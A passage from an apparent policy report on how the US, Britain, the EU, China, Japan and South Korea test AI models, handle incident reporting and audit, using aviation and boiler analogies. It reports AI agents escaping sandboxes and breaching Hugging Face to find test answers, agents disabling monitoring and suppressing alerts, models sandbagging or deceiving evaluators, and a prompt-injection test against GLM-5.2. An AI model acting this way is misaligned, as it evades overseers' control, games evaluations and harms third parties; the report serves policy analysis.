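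The public cannot easily assess the Trump administration's AI review framework because it is secret. An official confirmed on 3 August that it was finished but gave no details, according to *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026). CBS News reported in September that it was still unpublished. It remained so in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that were still unknown, including which models the framework covers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that the government largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework to industry. If those developers do not know the rules, they can hardly follow them, and their models cannot be recalled after release.

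The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies a different weakness. The NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models cross it, and no outside expert checks its work. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not take money from developers, assess the tests, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. This review would take time, though the centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings.

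The American arrangement for AI has some of the force of state approval, but it lacks the published standards, deadlines and written reasons that let drug companies know where they stand with the FDA.

### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute, like its American counterpart, tests models by agreement. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before release. The British institute has a larger public profile and a more stable budget than the American one. It depends on foreign companies, because Britain's only major frontier laboratory, Google DeepMind, has an American owner.

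This dependence has become more serious. Reports emerged in the same year as the American order that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold new models from the institute. Conner lists as an open question whether the secret framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The 1963 drugs committee was in a much stronger position because the companies it dealt with needed British doctors to prescribe their products.

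The British arrangement has so far lasted three years without a law, longer than a sceptic would have guessed in 2023. But those years included several scares over AI and much political attention, so it is unclear whether access would last through a decade with fewer scares and less attention.

### The European Union

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to reduce the risks they find. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations fall into this group unless the developer can show otherwise. No authority has to approve a model before release, which makes the system similar to the American one for cars.

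After a model is released, the European Commission can run its own evaluations, appoint independent experts, and in serious cases require the developer to withdraw the model. It can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Under the EU AI Act's timetable, these powers began on 2 August 2026. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

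The Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, and developers who sign can use the Code to show that they follow the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model's risks around the time of release. They also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one that has already gone through this process or they cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception may be common for a while because there are few skilled evaluators.

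Separate EU rules cover AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring. Most makers of these "high-risk" systems will assess their own products against shared technical standards. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the EU postponed the deadlines for complying to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, while duties to disclose AI-made content and chatbots began on schedule. The Commission gave the unfinished standards as one reason for the delay.

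The same text applies in Ireland and Germany, so the EU offers a future test of the fit argument. The argument would gain support if companies and national authorities carried out the high-risk assessments more carefully where industry associations are strong. This comparison won't be possible before 2028. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that Germany has also set up its own AI Security Institute. That body is too new to have a record.

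### China's filing system

China is the only one of these places that generally requires a state office to clear AI services before the public can use them. *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (Carr, 2026) traces this system to 2022, when regulators began requiring companies to register their recommendation algorithms. The 2023 rules on generative AI extended this requirement to chatbots and similar services that can influence public opinion.

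The provider first carries out a security assessment, following a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. The provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and needs acceptable answers to 90 per cent. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions. It must also refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones, so a provider cannot pass by having the model refuse everything. The provider then sends the results to its provincial cyberspace office, which reviews them, often tests the model itself, and passes the file to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

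This is effectively state approval, but its reach is narrow. The CAC had proposed broader controls in early 2023, but the legal scholar Jeremy Daum noticed that many of the strictest provisions had given way to promoting the industry (quoted in Teng, 2023). The final rules cover services open to the public and exclude research and development, so a company can use a powerful model internally, or build one for research, without filing anything.

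The questions are mostly about content. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups, starting with violations of "core socialist values", then discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringement of people's rights. In July 2026 a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology invited companies to help build a new safety benchmark. According to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), the benchmark will also cover 31 risks in five categories, which suggests that the centre started from the same list. Its six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. None of them is about whether a model can help someone break into a network or make a weapon, which British and American testers spend much of their time on.

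The most recent official framework, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), takes a much wider view of the dangers. The standards committee published it in September under the CAC's guidance. It describes models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities, or deliberately perform worse when they recognise a test, as well as models that broke out of test environments into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour calls the validity of safety evaluation into question. The problem resembles Volkswagen's, except that the AI developer may not have intended the cheating or know about it.

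TC260 also notes weaknesses in both closed and open models. Outsiders find it hard to check a closed model's safeguards. Users can remove the safeguards from an open model, and its developer cannot fix every copy in circulation. If a company publishes a model's weights after its filing is approved, it cannot control the versions that other people modify.

The framework is not binding, though, and its stated first priority is promoting innovation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which discussed the previous edition, observed that the CAC had not rushed into new binding law since the generative AI rules and was keeping its influence through yearly TC260 updates. In October 2025, China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law that commits the state to better risk monitoring and evaluation, according to the newsletter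 AI Safety in China. In November 2026, officials were preparing standards to cover AI from development to deployment. These would close part of the gap for research, but AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable for them.

### Counting published tests in China

The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6% of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 (summarised in China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026).

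| What the researchers found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result that matched the specific model | 31 | 3.6 per cent |
| Of these, a result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1 per cent |
| Some safety disclosure, but no matching result | 13 | 1.5 per cent |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9 per cent |

These numbers are low enough to show that Chinese developers do not routinely publish test results, but they are much weaker evidence about whether developers test. A provider that filed with the CAC necessarily has test results, but it sends them to officials and need not publish them. SemiAnalysis also accepts that companies may have tested in private. The count goes back to 2021, before the filing rules, and probably includes many minor model variants, which few developers anywhere would test separately. Without a comparable count of American releases, one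 also cannot tell how far behind the Chinese companies are.

State-linked testers provide a partial check. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated one "controllable risk", three low risk and nine medium risk. ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, reports in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that CAICT has found serious risks in Chinese models but anonymises most of its results. Anonymous results cannot be matched to models, so they would add nothing to SemiAnalysis's 31.

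CAICT has at least kept updating its safety benchmark. ChinAI's *Abandoned* checked whether three Chinese safety benchmarks had been updated, including CAICT's, which was first released in April 2024. CAICT published a new edition for AI agents in the second quarter of 2026, and ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)* (2026) reports that the agents mostly followed the content rules but often behaved harmfully in other ways. One would expect this pattern if developers had worked hardest on what the filing test measures.

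Foreign testers can also examine open models without anyone's permission. CAISI, the American institute, tested GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai by trying to hijack it with instructions hidden in emails, calendar events and documents. Z.ai had reported no results of its own on this kind of attack.

Some Chinese AI companies have begun to disclose more. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that DeepSeek has published a policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax said it had withheld some abilities of its new M4 model from the public version after the model escaped a secure environment during tests and attacked the company's own systems. Both private companies took these steps voluntarily, though one might expect a ministry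 to make such decisions in China's economy.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, three months after Britain, and published a guide to evaluating AI safety that September. The institute mostly writes methods for others to use. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on cooperation and sets no penalties, so a developer that ignores the guide risks little more than damage to its reputation.

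South Korea has gone further than Japan in law. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, to assess and reduce their risks. The models do not need state approval, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Both countries require state approval for drugs, but only Japan requires it for cars, so neither country is simply applying its usual approach to product approval to AI.

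### How the predictions are doing

AI has had no quiet years yet, so the evidence can only show whether practice has begun to move in the direction the fit argument predicts.

| Place | Who tests before release | Power to stop a release | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Developers, and government experts by agreement | No licensing power, but the government shut down Fable 5 | Developers' reports and some official findings; the framework is secret |
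| Britain | Developers, and the AI Security Institute by agreement | None | Some of the institute's findings |
| European Union | Developers, with outside evaluators under the Code | The Commission can act after release | Little beyond what developers publish |
| China | Providers, then cyberspace officials | Yes, for services open to the public | Lists of approved services, few results |
| Japan | Developers, following voluntary guides | None | Guides and what developers publish |
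| South Korea | Developers of the largest models, by law | No approval stage | What developers publish |

The prediction for liberal economies was that outside testing would depend on agreements with a few developers and shrink when attention faded. Testing does depend on agreements in both the United States and Britain, but attention has not faded, so the second part of the prediction is untested. The argument also gave no reason to expect that the American government would suspend a model, or that security agencies would take over decisions from a standards institute. The two countries started with nearly identical institutes and diverged within a year, which is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on both being liberal economies.

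Shared test methods can be expected to arrive late in coordinated economies and then last. Germany set up its institute about three years after Britain did, and Europe's technical standards are behind schedule. Japan's early guide counts against the prediction, though it is voluntary and therefore a weak form of shared method. It is also hard to tell whether delays come from a country's institutions or from its lack of frontier developers. Germany, for example, had little to test in 2023.

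The prediction for state-led economies was that almost every model would pass an official test and that favoured companies would be treated more leniently. China has an official test, but the CAC publishes only the services that complete the filing process, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate. The 2023 retreat looks like leniency, but it helped the whole industry rather than particular companies. Mills reports that in 2026 the CAC sanctioned two ByteDance apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for breaking the rules on labelling AI-made content, so even a large national company can be punished. Labelling rules are easy to enforce, however. A better test of favouritism would be whether officials have ever delayed a major release by a company that a city or ministry was counting on, and for how long.

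## Incident reporting

Regulators usually learn of a near miss only if someone at the company reports it, and that person may have good reasons to keep quiet. Aviation authorities have worked on this problem for 50 years, and their records are the best available evidence on what makes people report near misses.

### The engineer's choice

The Calder engineer who found that a model had switched off part of its log can report this or say nothing. If the engineer considers only the personal consequences, reporting is the better choice when:

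benefit of reporting − expected cost of reporting > −(expected cost of silence)

An expected cost is the chance of a bad outcome multiplied by the harm it would do. The amounts here are invented and given in thousands of euros. Seeing the weakness fixed is worth 4 to the engineer. Reporting it carries a 10 per cent chance of punishment costing 100, a 2 per cent chance of a lawsuit costing 200, and a 20 per cent chance of bad publicity costing 20. If the engineer stays silent, there is a 3 per cent chance that someone else finds out and Calder punishes the engineer, again costing 100, so the expected cost of silence is 3.

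Suppose confidentiality halves the chance of punishment and lawsuits, because few people learn who reported, and cuts the chance of publicity to 5 per cent. Under immunity, the employer and the regulator promise not to punish anyone on the basis of a report, but outsiders can still sue.

| | No protection | Confidentiality | Immunity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lawsuits | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
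| Bad publicity | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total expected cost | 18 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Benefit minus cost | −14 | −4 | −4 | +1 |
| Better than silence (−3)? | No | No | No | Yes |

A legal duty to report would not help much on its own. To make the unprotected engineer report, the penalty for silence would have to rise from 100 to about 470, because the chance of discovery is only 3 per cent. If a crash had a 90 per cent chance of discovery, the expected penalty for silence would already be 90 at the existing penalty. This is probably why accidents usually reach the authorities and near misses often don't.

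Fear is only part of the reason people don't report incidents. EUROCONTROL's *ATM Incident Reporting Culture* (2005) describes a staff survey at NATS, the British air traffic service. Controllers gave four main reasons for not reporting: they expected blame, the form took too long, they thought nobody would act on the report, and they expected no reply. If the Calder engineer thinks nobody will act, the benefit falls from 4 to 0, and reporting is no better than silence even with both protections. In *Drawing the Line*, the psychologist Patrick Hudson adds that people worry about looking unprofessional or bringing their superiors unwelcome news.

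Calder then faces a similar choice about whether to tell a regulator. If it does, its rivals would get much of the benefit, because they could fix the same weakness in their own systems, while Calder would bear the lawsuits and publicity. So a company can report too little even if all its engineers are honest with their managers.

### American pilots and NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop near Washington after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

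The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. According to *FAA History Lesson* (2007), a blog post that quotes the agency's chronology, the pilots' union was sceptical and wanted a third party to handle the reports. The FAA soon agreed and asked NASA to take over. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began work on 15 April 1976.

Anyone can send NASA a report. Staff remove details that could identify people and return the part of the form with the reporter's name as a receipt. They normally keep no copy of that part, so NASA has no name to give to a court or an employer. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with names included.

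The immunity is narrower than people often assume. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the agency may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
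- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days.

The FAA does not use the reports as evidence, but it can act on what it learns from other sources. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude may already be on a radar recording, so filing a report works partly as insurance. It reduces the consequences if someone else discovers the mistake, which makes silence less attractive. The system therefore probably collects more reports of mistakes that pilots think somebody noticed than of mistakes that nobody could have seen.

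NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to a NASA programme briefing. Growth in air travel and online filing must explain some of the increase. The system has lasted five decades, including long periods without a major scandal, so it passes the test for taking root. NASA also credits it with a large part in the 1981 rule that limits cockpit conversation during critical parts of a flight.

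Frank near-miss reporting seems to have survived in the United States, despite the country's adversarial legalism, because the government kept the reports away from both the enforcers and the courts.

### Denmark's law

In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law forced its aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by a director at the authority. The loss of confidentiality is a plausible cause, but two years of counts from a small country are thin evidence.

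In 2000 the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on national television why controllers did not report their mistakes. A parliamentary committee then heard from the aviation industry's organisations, and in 2001 parliament unanimously changed the law. The new system, in force from August 2001, combined a duty to report with immunity and confidentiality. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes the law as the only one in Denmark that guarantees immunity for an otherwise punishable offence. Controllers, pilots and mechanics must report, and can be fined if they don't. Those who report within 72 hours are protected from prosecution and discipline unless the event involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing a reporter's identity is an offence.

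Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received 20 reports in the first 24 hours after the new law took effect and 980 in the first year, compared with 15 in the year before. EUROCONTROL warns against comparing these totals directly, because the law also made controllers report many events they had previously been free to ignore. Incidents in which aircraft came too close together were reportable both before and after the law, so they allow a fairer comparison. According to GAIN Working Group E, an aviation safety group, reports of these incidents roughly tripled, from 15 in the year before the law to between 40 and 50 in the year after.

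Pilots also reported more. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) found that flight reports had risen by more than 75 per cent, and listed 3,617 reports of all kinds for 2002. Christensen's average of about 3,700 a year up to March 2007 suggests the increase lasted.

It is harder to tell whether the reports made flying safer. They showed that private pilots were entering runways without permission, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout. The authority ran a campaign in late 2002, and reported incidents of this kind rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. The campaign may have worked, or pilots may have become tired of reporting, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which.

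Danish controllers began to trust the new system almost at once, which counts against the claim in step 2 of the fit argument that governments cannot create trust quickly. However, the controllers' own association had asked for the law, Naviair's managers supported it, and the investigators were mostly working controllers whom their colleagues respected. The law removed an obstacle for organisations that already worked together. NATS studied other safety-critical organisations and found that staff usually took four or five years to accept a reporting system, and that a system could take ten years to mature.

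### A prosecution in Japan

In January 2001 two Japan Airlines jumbo jets nearly collided over the Pacific after a trainee controller and the supervisor confused the planes' flight numbers. The sudden manoeuvre that avoided the collision injured about 100 people. Prosecutors charged both controllers with professional negligence, the first such case in Japan over a near miss.

The Tokyo District Court acquitted the controllers in 2006. The Japan Times (2006) reported the judge's view that they could not have foreseen the accident and that their mistake had not caused it. The Tokyo High Court reversed the verdict in 2008, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions by four votes to one on 26 October 2010. The Japan Times (2010) noted that even the majority did not hold the controllers solely responsible. A later Japan Times report (2010) gives their sentences as 12 and 18 months, both suspended.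 They also lost their jobs, because the rules for Japanese public servants required dismissal.

The international federation of controllers, IFATCA, condemned the ruling. According to FlightGlobal, it objected to prosecutors using material from an official safety investigation because people will then stop cooperating with investigators. In a letter printed in IFATCA's *The Controller* (2006), the two controllers also complained that Japan delayed the accident investigation's findings by not fully separating it from the police investigation.

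The delay may have contributed to a later accident. During the near collision, one crew followed the controller's instruction although the aircraft's collision alarm advised the opposite. SKYbrary's *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001* reports that investigators found the international rules unclear on which to follow. On 1 July 2002, days before the Japanese investigators published their final report, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany after a similar conflict between a controller and an alarm, and 71 people died. The rules changed only after this collision. An earlier report might not have changed them in time, but the case shows that lives may be at risk when lawyers and safety investigators compete for the same evidence.

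### Criminal law or type of economy

Denmark and Japan are both coordinated economies, but they treated air traffic controllers' mistakes in nearly opposite ways. Britain, a liberal economy, had a policy much like Denmark's. EUROCONTROL reports that the British regulator had promised not to take legal action over events reported to it, and that an American rule of October 2001 on flight data programmes followed the British example. A country's type of economy is therefore a poor predictor of whether it protects people who report incidents.

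Criminal law seems a better predictor, but the comparison is imperfect. The Danish immunity excludes accidents, and the Japanese near collision injured so many people that Danish prosecutors might also have been free to bring charges. The Japanese case also provides little evidence of how many reports controllers filed before and after it. Japan started VOICES, a confidential voluntary programme for aviation, in 2014, which at least suggests that its authorities saw a gap.

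EUROCONTROL's Europe-wide findings are stronger evidence. The organisation identified fear of prosecution and fear of disclosure as the two main legal obstacles to reporting, and concluded that the international and European rules were already adequate but that problems arose in how individual countries applied them. The same reporting rule therefore had different effects depending on each country's prosecutors and disclosure laws, much as Teubner's account of legal irritants would suggest.

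The EU has since tried to narrow these differences. A 2014 regulation requires reporting and protects reporters in all member states, and the European Commission (2020) found in a review that the regulation had increased the number of reports and improved their quality. Member states with liberal and coordinated market economies now have the same protections, which is a further reason to doubt that reporting depends on how companies raise money or train staff.

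The type of economy may have influenced the details somewhat. Denmark made reporting compulsory, and Naviair set up a forum where airline safety officers meet twice a year to share what they have learned. This resembles the use of associations in coordinated economies. The American system is voluntary and relies on a neutral agency. But unions helped shape both systems, so even this contrast is modest.

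### Hidden deaths in China

Since 2007, companies in China have had to report workplace accidents to the local government within an hour, and concealing one can bring fines of millions of yuan. But the local officials who receive these reports may also face consequences for them.

*The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang, 2017) studies a programme that China introduced in 2004. It gave each province ceilings for several kinds of accidental death, and exceeding a ceiling hurt officials' chances of promotion. Far more provinces reported deaths just below a ceiling than just above it, which suggests that officials manipulated the counts, since accurate reporting should have produced similar numbers of provinces on both sides. Reported deaths fell more in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives, so some of the improvement may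 have been real.

In January 2021, an explosion at a gold mine in Qixia, Shandong province, trapped 22 miners, and higher authorities did not hear of it for about 30 hours. They later dismissed the city's Party secretary and mayor. A one-hour reporting deadline and severe penalties did not get the accident reported on time when the people who should have passed on the news expected to lose their posts over it.

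This supports the prediction that state-led economies will hide incidents that embarrass local officials, though mines differ a great deal from software. But a state-led economy can also adopt confidential reporting. China's main civil aviation university has run such a system, modelled on the American one, since the mid-2000s, and in both countries the body that collects the reports is not the regulator.

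### What AI developers must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to manage their risks and disclose how they do it, and gives public bodies ways to check. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the same model.

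| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Reports stay out of public records; safety staff have protection from retaliation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The state's general whistleblower law |
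| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | The Commission's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's whistleblower directive |
| China, 2025 cybersecurity incident measures | Cyberspace offices, or sector regulators and police for critical infrastructure | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Lighter or no penalty for operators who took precautions and reported promptly |

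The Chinese measures cover network operators in general, so they apply to AI companies only when an event counts as a cybersecurity incident. China's 2023 generative AI rules require providers to report illegal content. The EU reporting duty covers only the most capable general-purpose models for now.

The protections in California, New York and the EU mostly help people who accuse their employer. A Californian safety engineer who warns the authorities about a catastrophic danger has legal protection from dismissal, and large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel. The American and Danish aviation systems also protect people who admit their own mistakes. If the Calder engineer had caused the logging failure by setting a permission wrongly, none of the three Western AI regimes would guarantee immunity for reporting it.

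China has come closest to writing leniency into its rules, but it mainly benefits the company, and officials decide when to grant it. China's reporting deadlines are also by far the shortest. Both features fit a state that wants to hear about incidents quickly and keep discretion over how to respond. They do little to address the problem at Qixia, where the officials themselves had something to lose.

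Who receives incident reports matters as much as when they are due. California's emergency office does not sue companies, which is an advantage, but the state's attorney general enforces SB 53 and can seek up to $1 million per violation. NASA was more clearly separated from the FAA, because it normally had no names to pass on. Singer and colleagues say that California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort incident information, and that it needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

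### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyberattack skills escaped from an environment that should have isolated them from the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to find answers to the test. The breach affected five customer datasets.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI told Hugging Face ten days after the break-in.

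Accounts differ on when OpenAI learned that its models had breached Hugging Face. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* relayed a Reuters report that the company was unaware until it read Hugging Face's post. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* gives OpenAI's account, that its security team noticed the unusual activity. If Reuters is right, a duty to report would not have led OpenAI to report anything in the first few days. Reporting rules for developers assume that the developer finds out first, but here the victim may have.

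*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted OpenAI's brief early disclosure with Hugging Face's detailed account. Executives at other AI companies demanded more (Fortune, 24 July 2026), and OpenAI promised a technical report. It published the 37-page report on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's coverage of the two reports (2026).

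METR's investigators found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). People had previously thought that only one or two agents were involved. The outside investigators therefore added a good deal to what was known, but they worked within dates that the company chose, whereas aviation investigators set their own scope.

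It is doubtful that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the break-in. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls, that this materially raise catastrophic risk, and that it happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could argue about each of these conditions. The European Code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches fits the event better, but it may not apply to experimental models that a company has never offered in Europe. If New York's 72-hour rule had been in force and had covered the break-in, it would probably have forced an earlier notice.

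### The lawsuit and later reports

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's general law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance law. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes the state calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

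The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. If the allegation is accurate, investigators with legal powers learned of about three times as many incidents as the public had.

The complaint also relies on what OpenAI chose to publish. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cited an October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report published a month later on how more capable models become harder to supervise. Company lawyers will notice that OpenAI's candid safety research became evidence against it.

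The same lawsuit could therefore make companies more or less likely to report incidents. Suppose reporting a serious incident would cost Calder €6 million in lawsuits and lost business, while concealing it would cost €30 million if discovered. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery, concealing it has an expected cost of €3 million, so Calder keeps quiet. If a case like California's raises the chance of discovery to 40 per cent, that expected cost rises to €12 million and Calder reports. But if the case also leads plaintiffs to use published reports, raising the cost of reporting to €15 million, Calder keeps quiet again.

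The civil penalties look too small to be decisive. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which would total roughly $300,000 if a court counted each unpublished incident once. California courts can also count the people a company misled, which could make the total much larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices and accept court orders on how it operates, which is a more serious threat.

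OpenAI kept publishing awkward findings after the subpoena, so an open investigation did not immediately silence it. It is too early to say whether the lawsuit will. Danish reports halved after 1997, which is a reason to worry, although those reporters were mostly individuals risking their careers, while OpenAI is a large company under intense public scrutiny. The aviation record supports a narrower rule that lets prosecutors pursue the underlying facts but not use a prompt report as evidence.

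Starting in 2027, California's emergency office must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incident reports it receives. A low count could mean that few incidents occurred, that the legal definition excluded most of them, or that companies concealed them. Comparing the summaries with what investigators obtain by subpoena would help distinguish between these explanations.

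## Third-party audit

Nineteenth-century factories ran on steam boilers, which sometimes exploded. An owner could save money by running a corroded boiler, and outsiders could not see the damage, so workers and neighbours depended on someone other than the owner to inspect it. The United States mostly left inspection to insurers, Germany to associations of boiler owners, and France to state engineers.

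### Three ways to inspect a boiler

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut in 1866, a year after boilers on the steamboat *Sultana* exploded and killed more than a thousand people. It insured boilers against explosion and sent inspectors to examine them. Hartford spent more of its premiums on inspection than on claims, which was good business because inspectors prevented explosions it would otherwise have had to pay for. The arrangement needed owners who wanted insurance, and enough boilers and explosions for the company to set a price.

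Boiler owners could still go without private inspection. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts wrote boiler rules two years later, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code in 1915, which most states eventually adopted. States let insurers' inspectors carry out the checks that the new laws required, so the private system lasted partly because governments made inspection compulsory.

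In 1866, after an explosion at a local brewery, about twenty boiler owners in Mannheim founded an inspection association. Members paid dues to the association, which employed the engineers, so no single owner could easily dismiss an inspector over a bad report. In the early 1870s Prussia exempted members of recognised associations from inspection by its own officials. This gave owners a reason to join and gave the associations, which could lose their recognition, a reason to be strict. The associations took the name TÜV, short for "technical inspection association", in the 1930s, and over time the state had them inspect vehicles, lifts and much else.

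France put high-pressure boilers under its state mining engineers in 1823. Manufacturers had to fit safety valves and test each boiler at several times its working pressure, under the engineers' supervision. Supervision required trained officials with secure salaries and enough standing to overrule a factory owner, and France already had them. State engineers still oversee pressure equipment today. French boiler owners also formed associations, the first at Mulhouse in 1867, and the state came to accept their inspections in place of some of its own.

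Counts of boiler explosions are a poor way to compare the American and German systems. Histories of the American code usually give at least 10,000 explosions in North America between 1870 and 1910, or about 250 a year, while German official statistics from the late nineteenth century usually list fewer than 30 a year. But the American lists came largely from newspaper reports and included many small failures, whereas German officials counted only ruptures large enough to release the pressure suddenly. Insurers had also never inspected many of the American boilers.

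Boilers broadly fit the three types of economy, but the details are less tidy. The founders in Hartford and Mannheim both drew on an association of steam users in Manchester, so the German solution came partly from liberal Britain. The American government inspected the boilers of passenger steamboats from 1838, and more strictly from 1852, while the country relied on insurers for boilers on land.

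The three arrangements may have lasted because no inspector's income depended on pleasing the owner of a particular boiler. Hartford lost money if its inspectors were careless, the German engineers worked for all the members together, and the French engineers drew a state salary.

### Random auditors in Gujarat

In many modern audits, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when a regulator changes this arrangement.

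Since 1996, under a court order, polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had needed a yearly environmental audit by a private firm. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system for two years and left the others to hire auditors as before. Under the new system:

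- The regulator assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper sampling.
- Independent engineers revisited a random fifth of the readings soon afterwards and took them again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), and their readings clustered just below the limit. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 per cent of plants exceeded it. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Plants in the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

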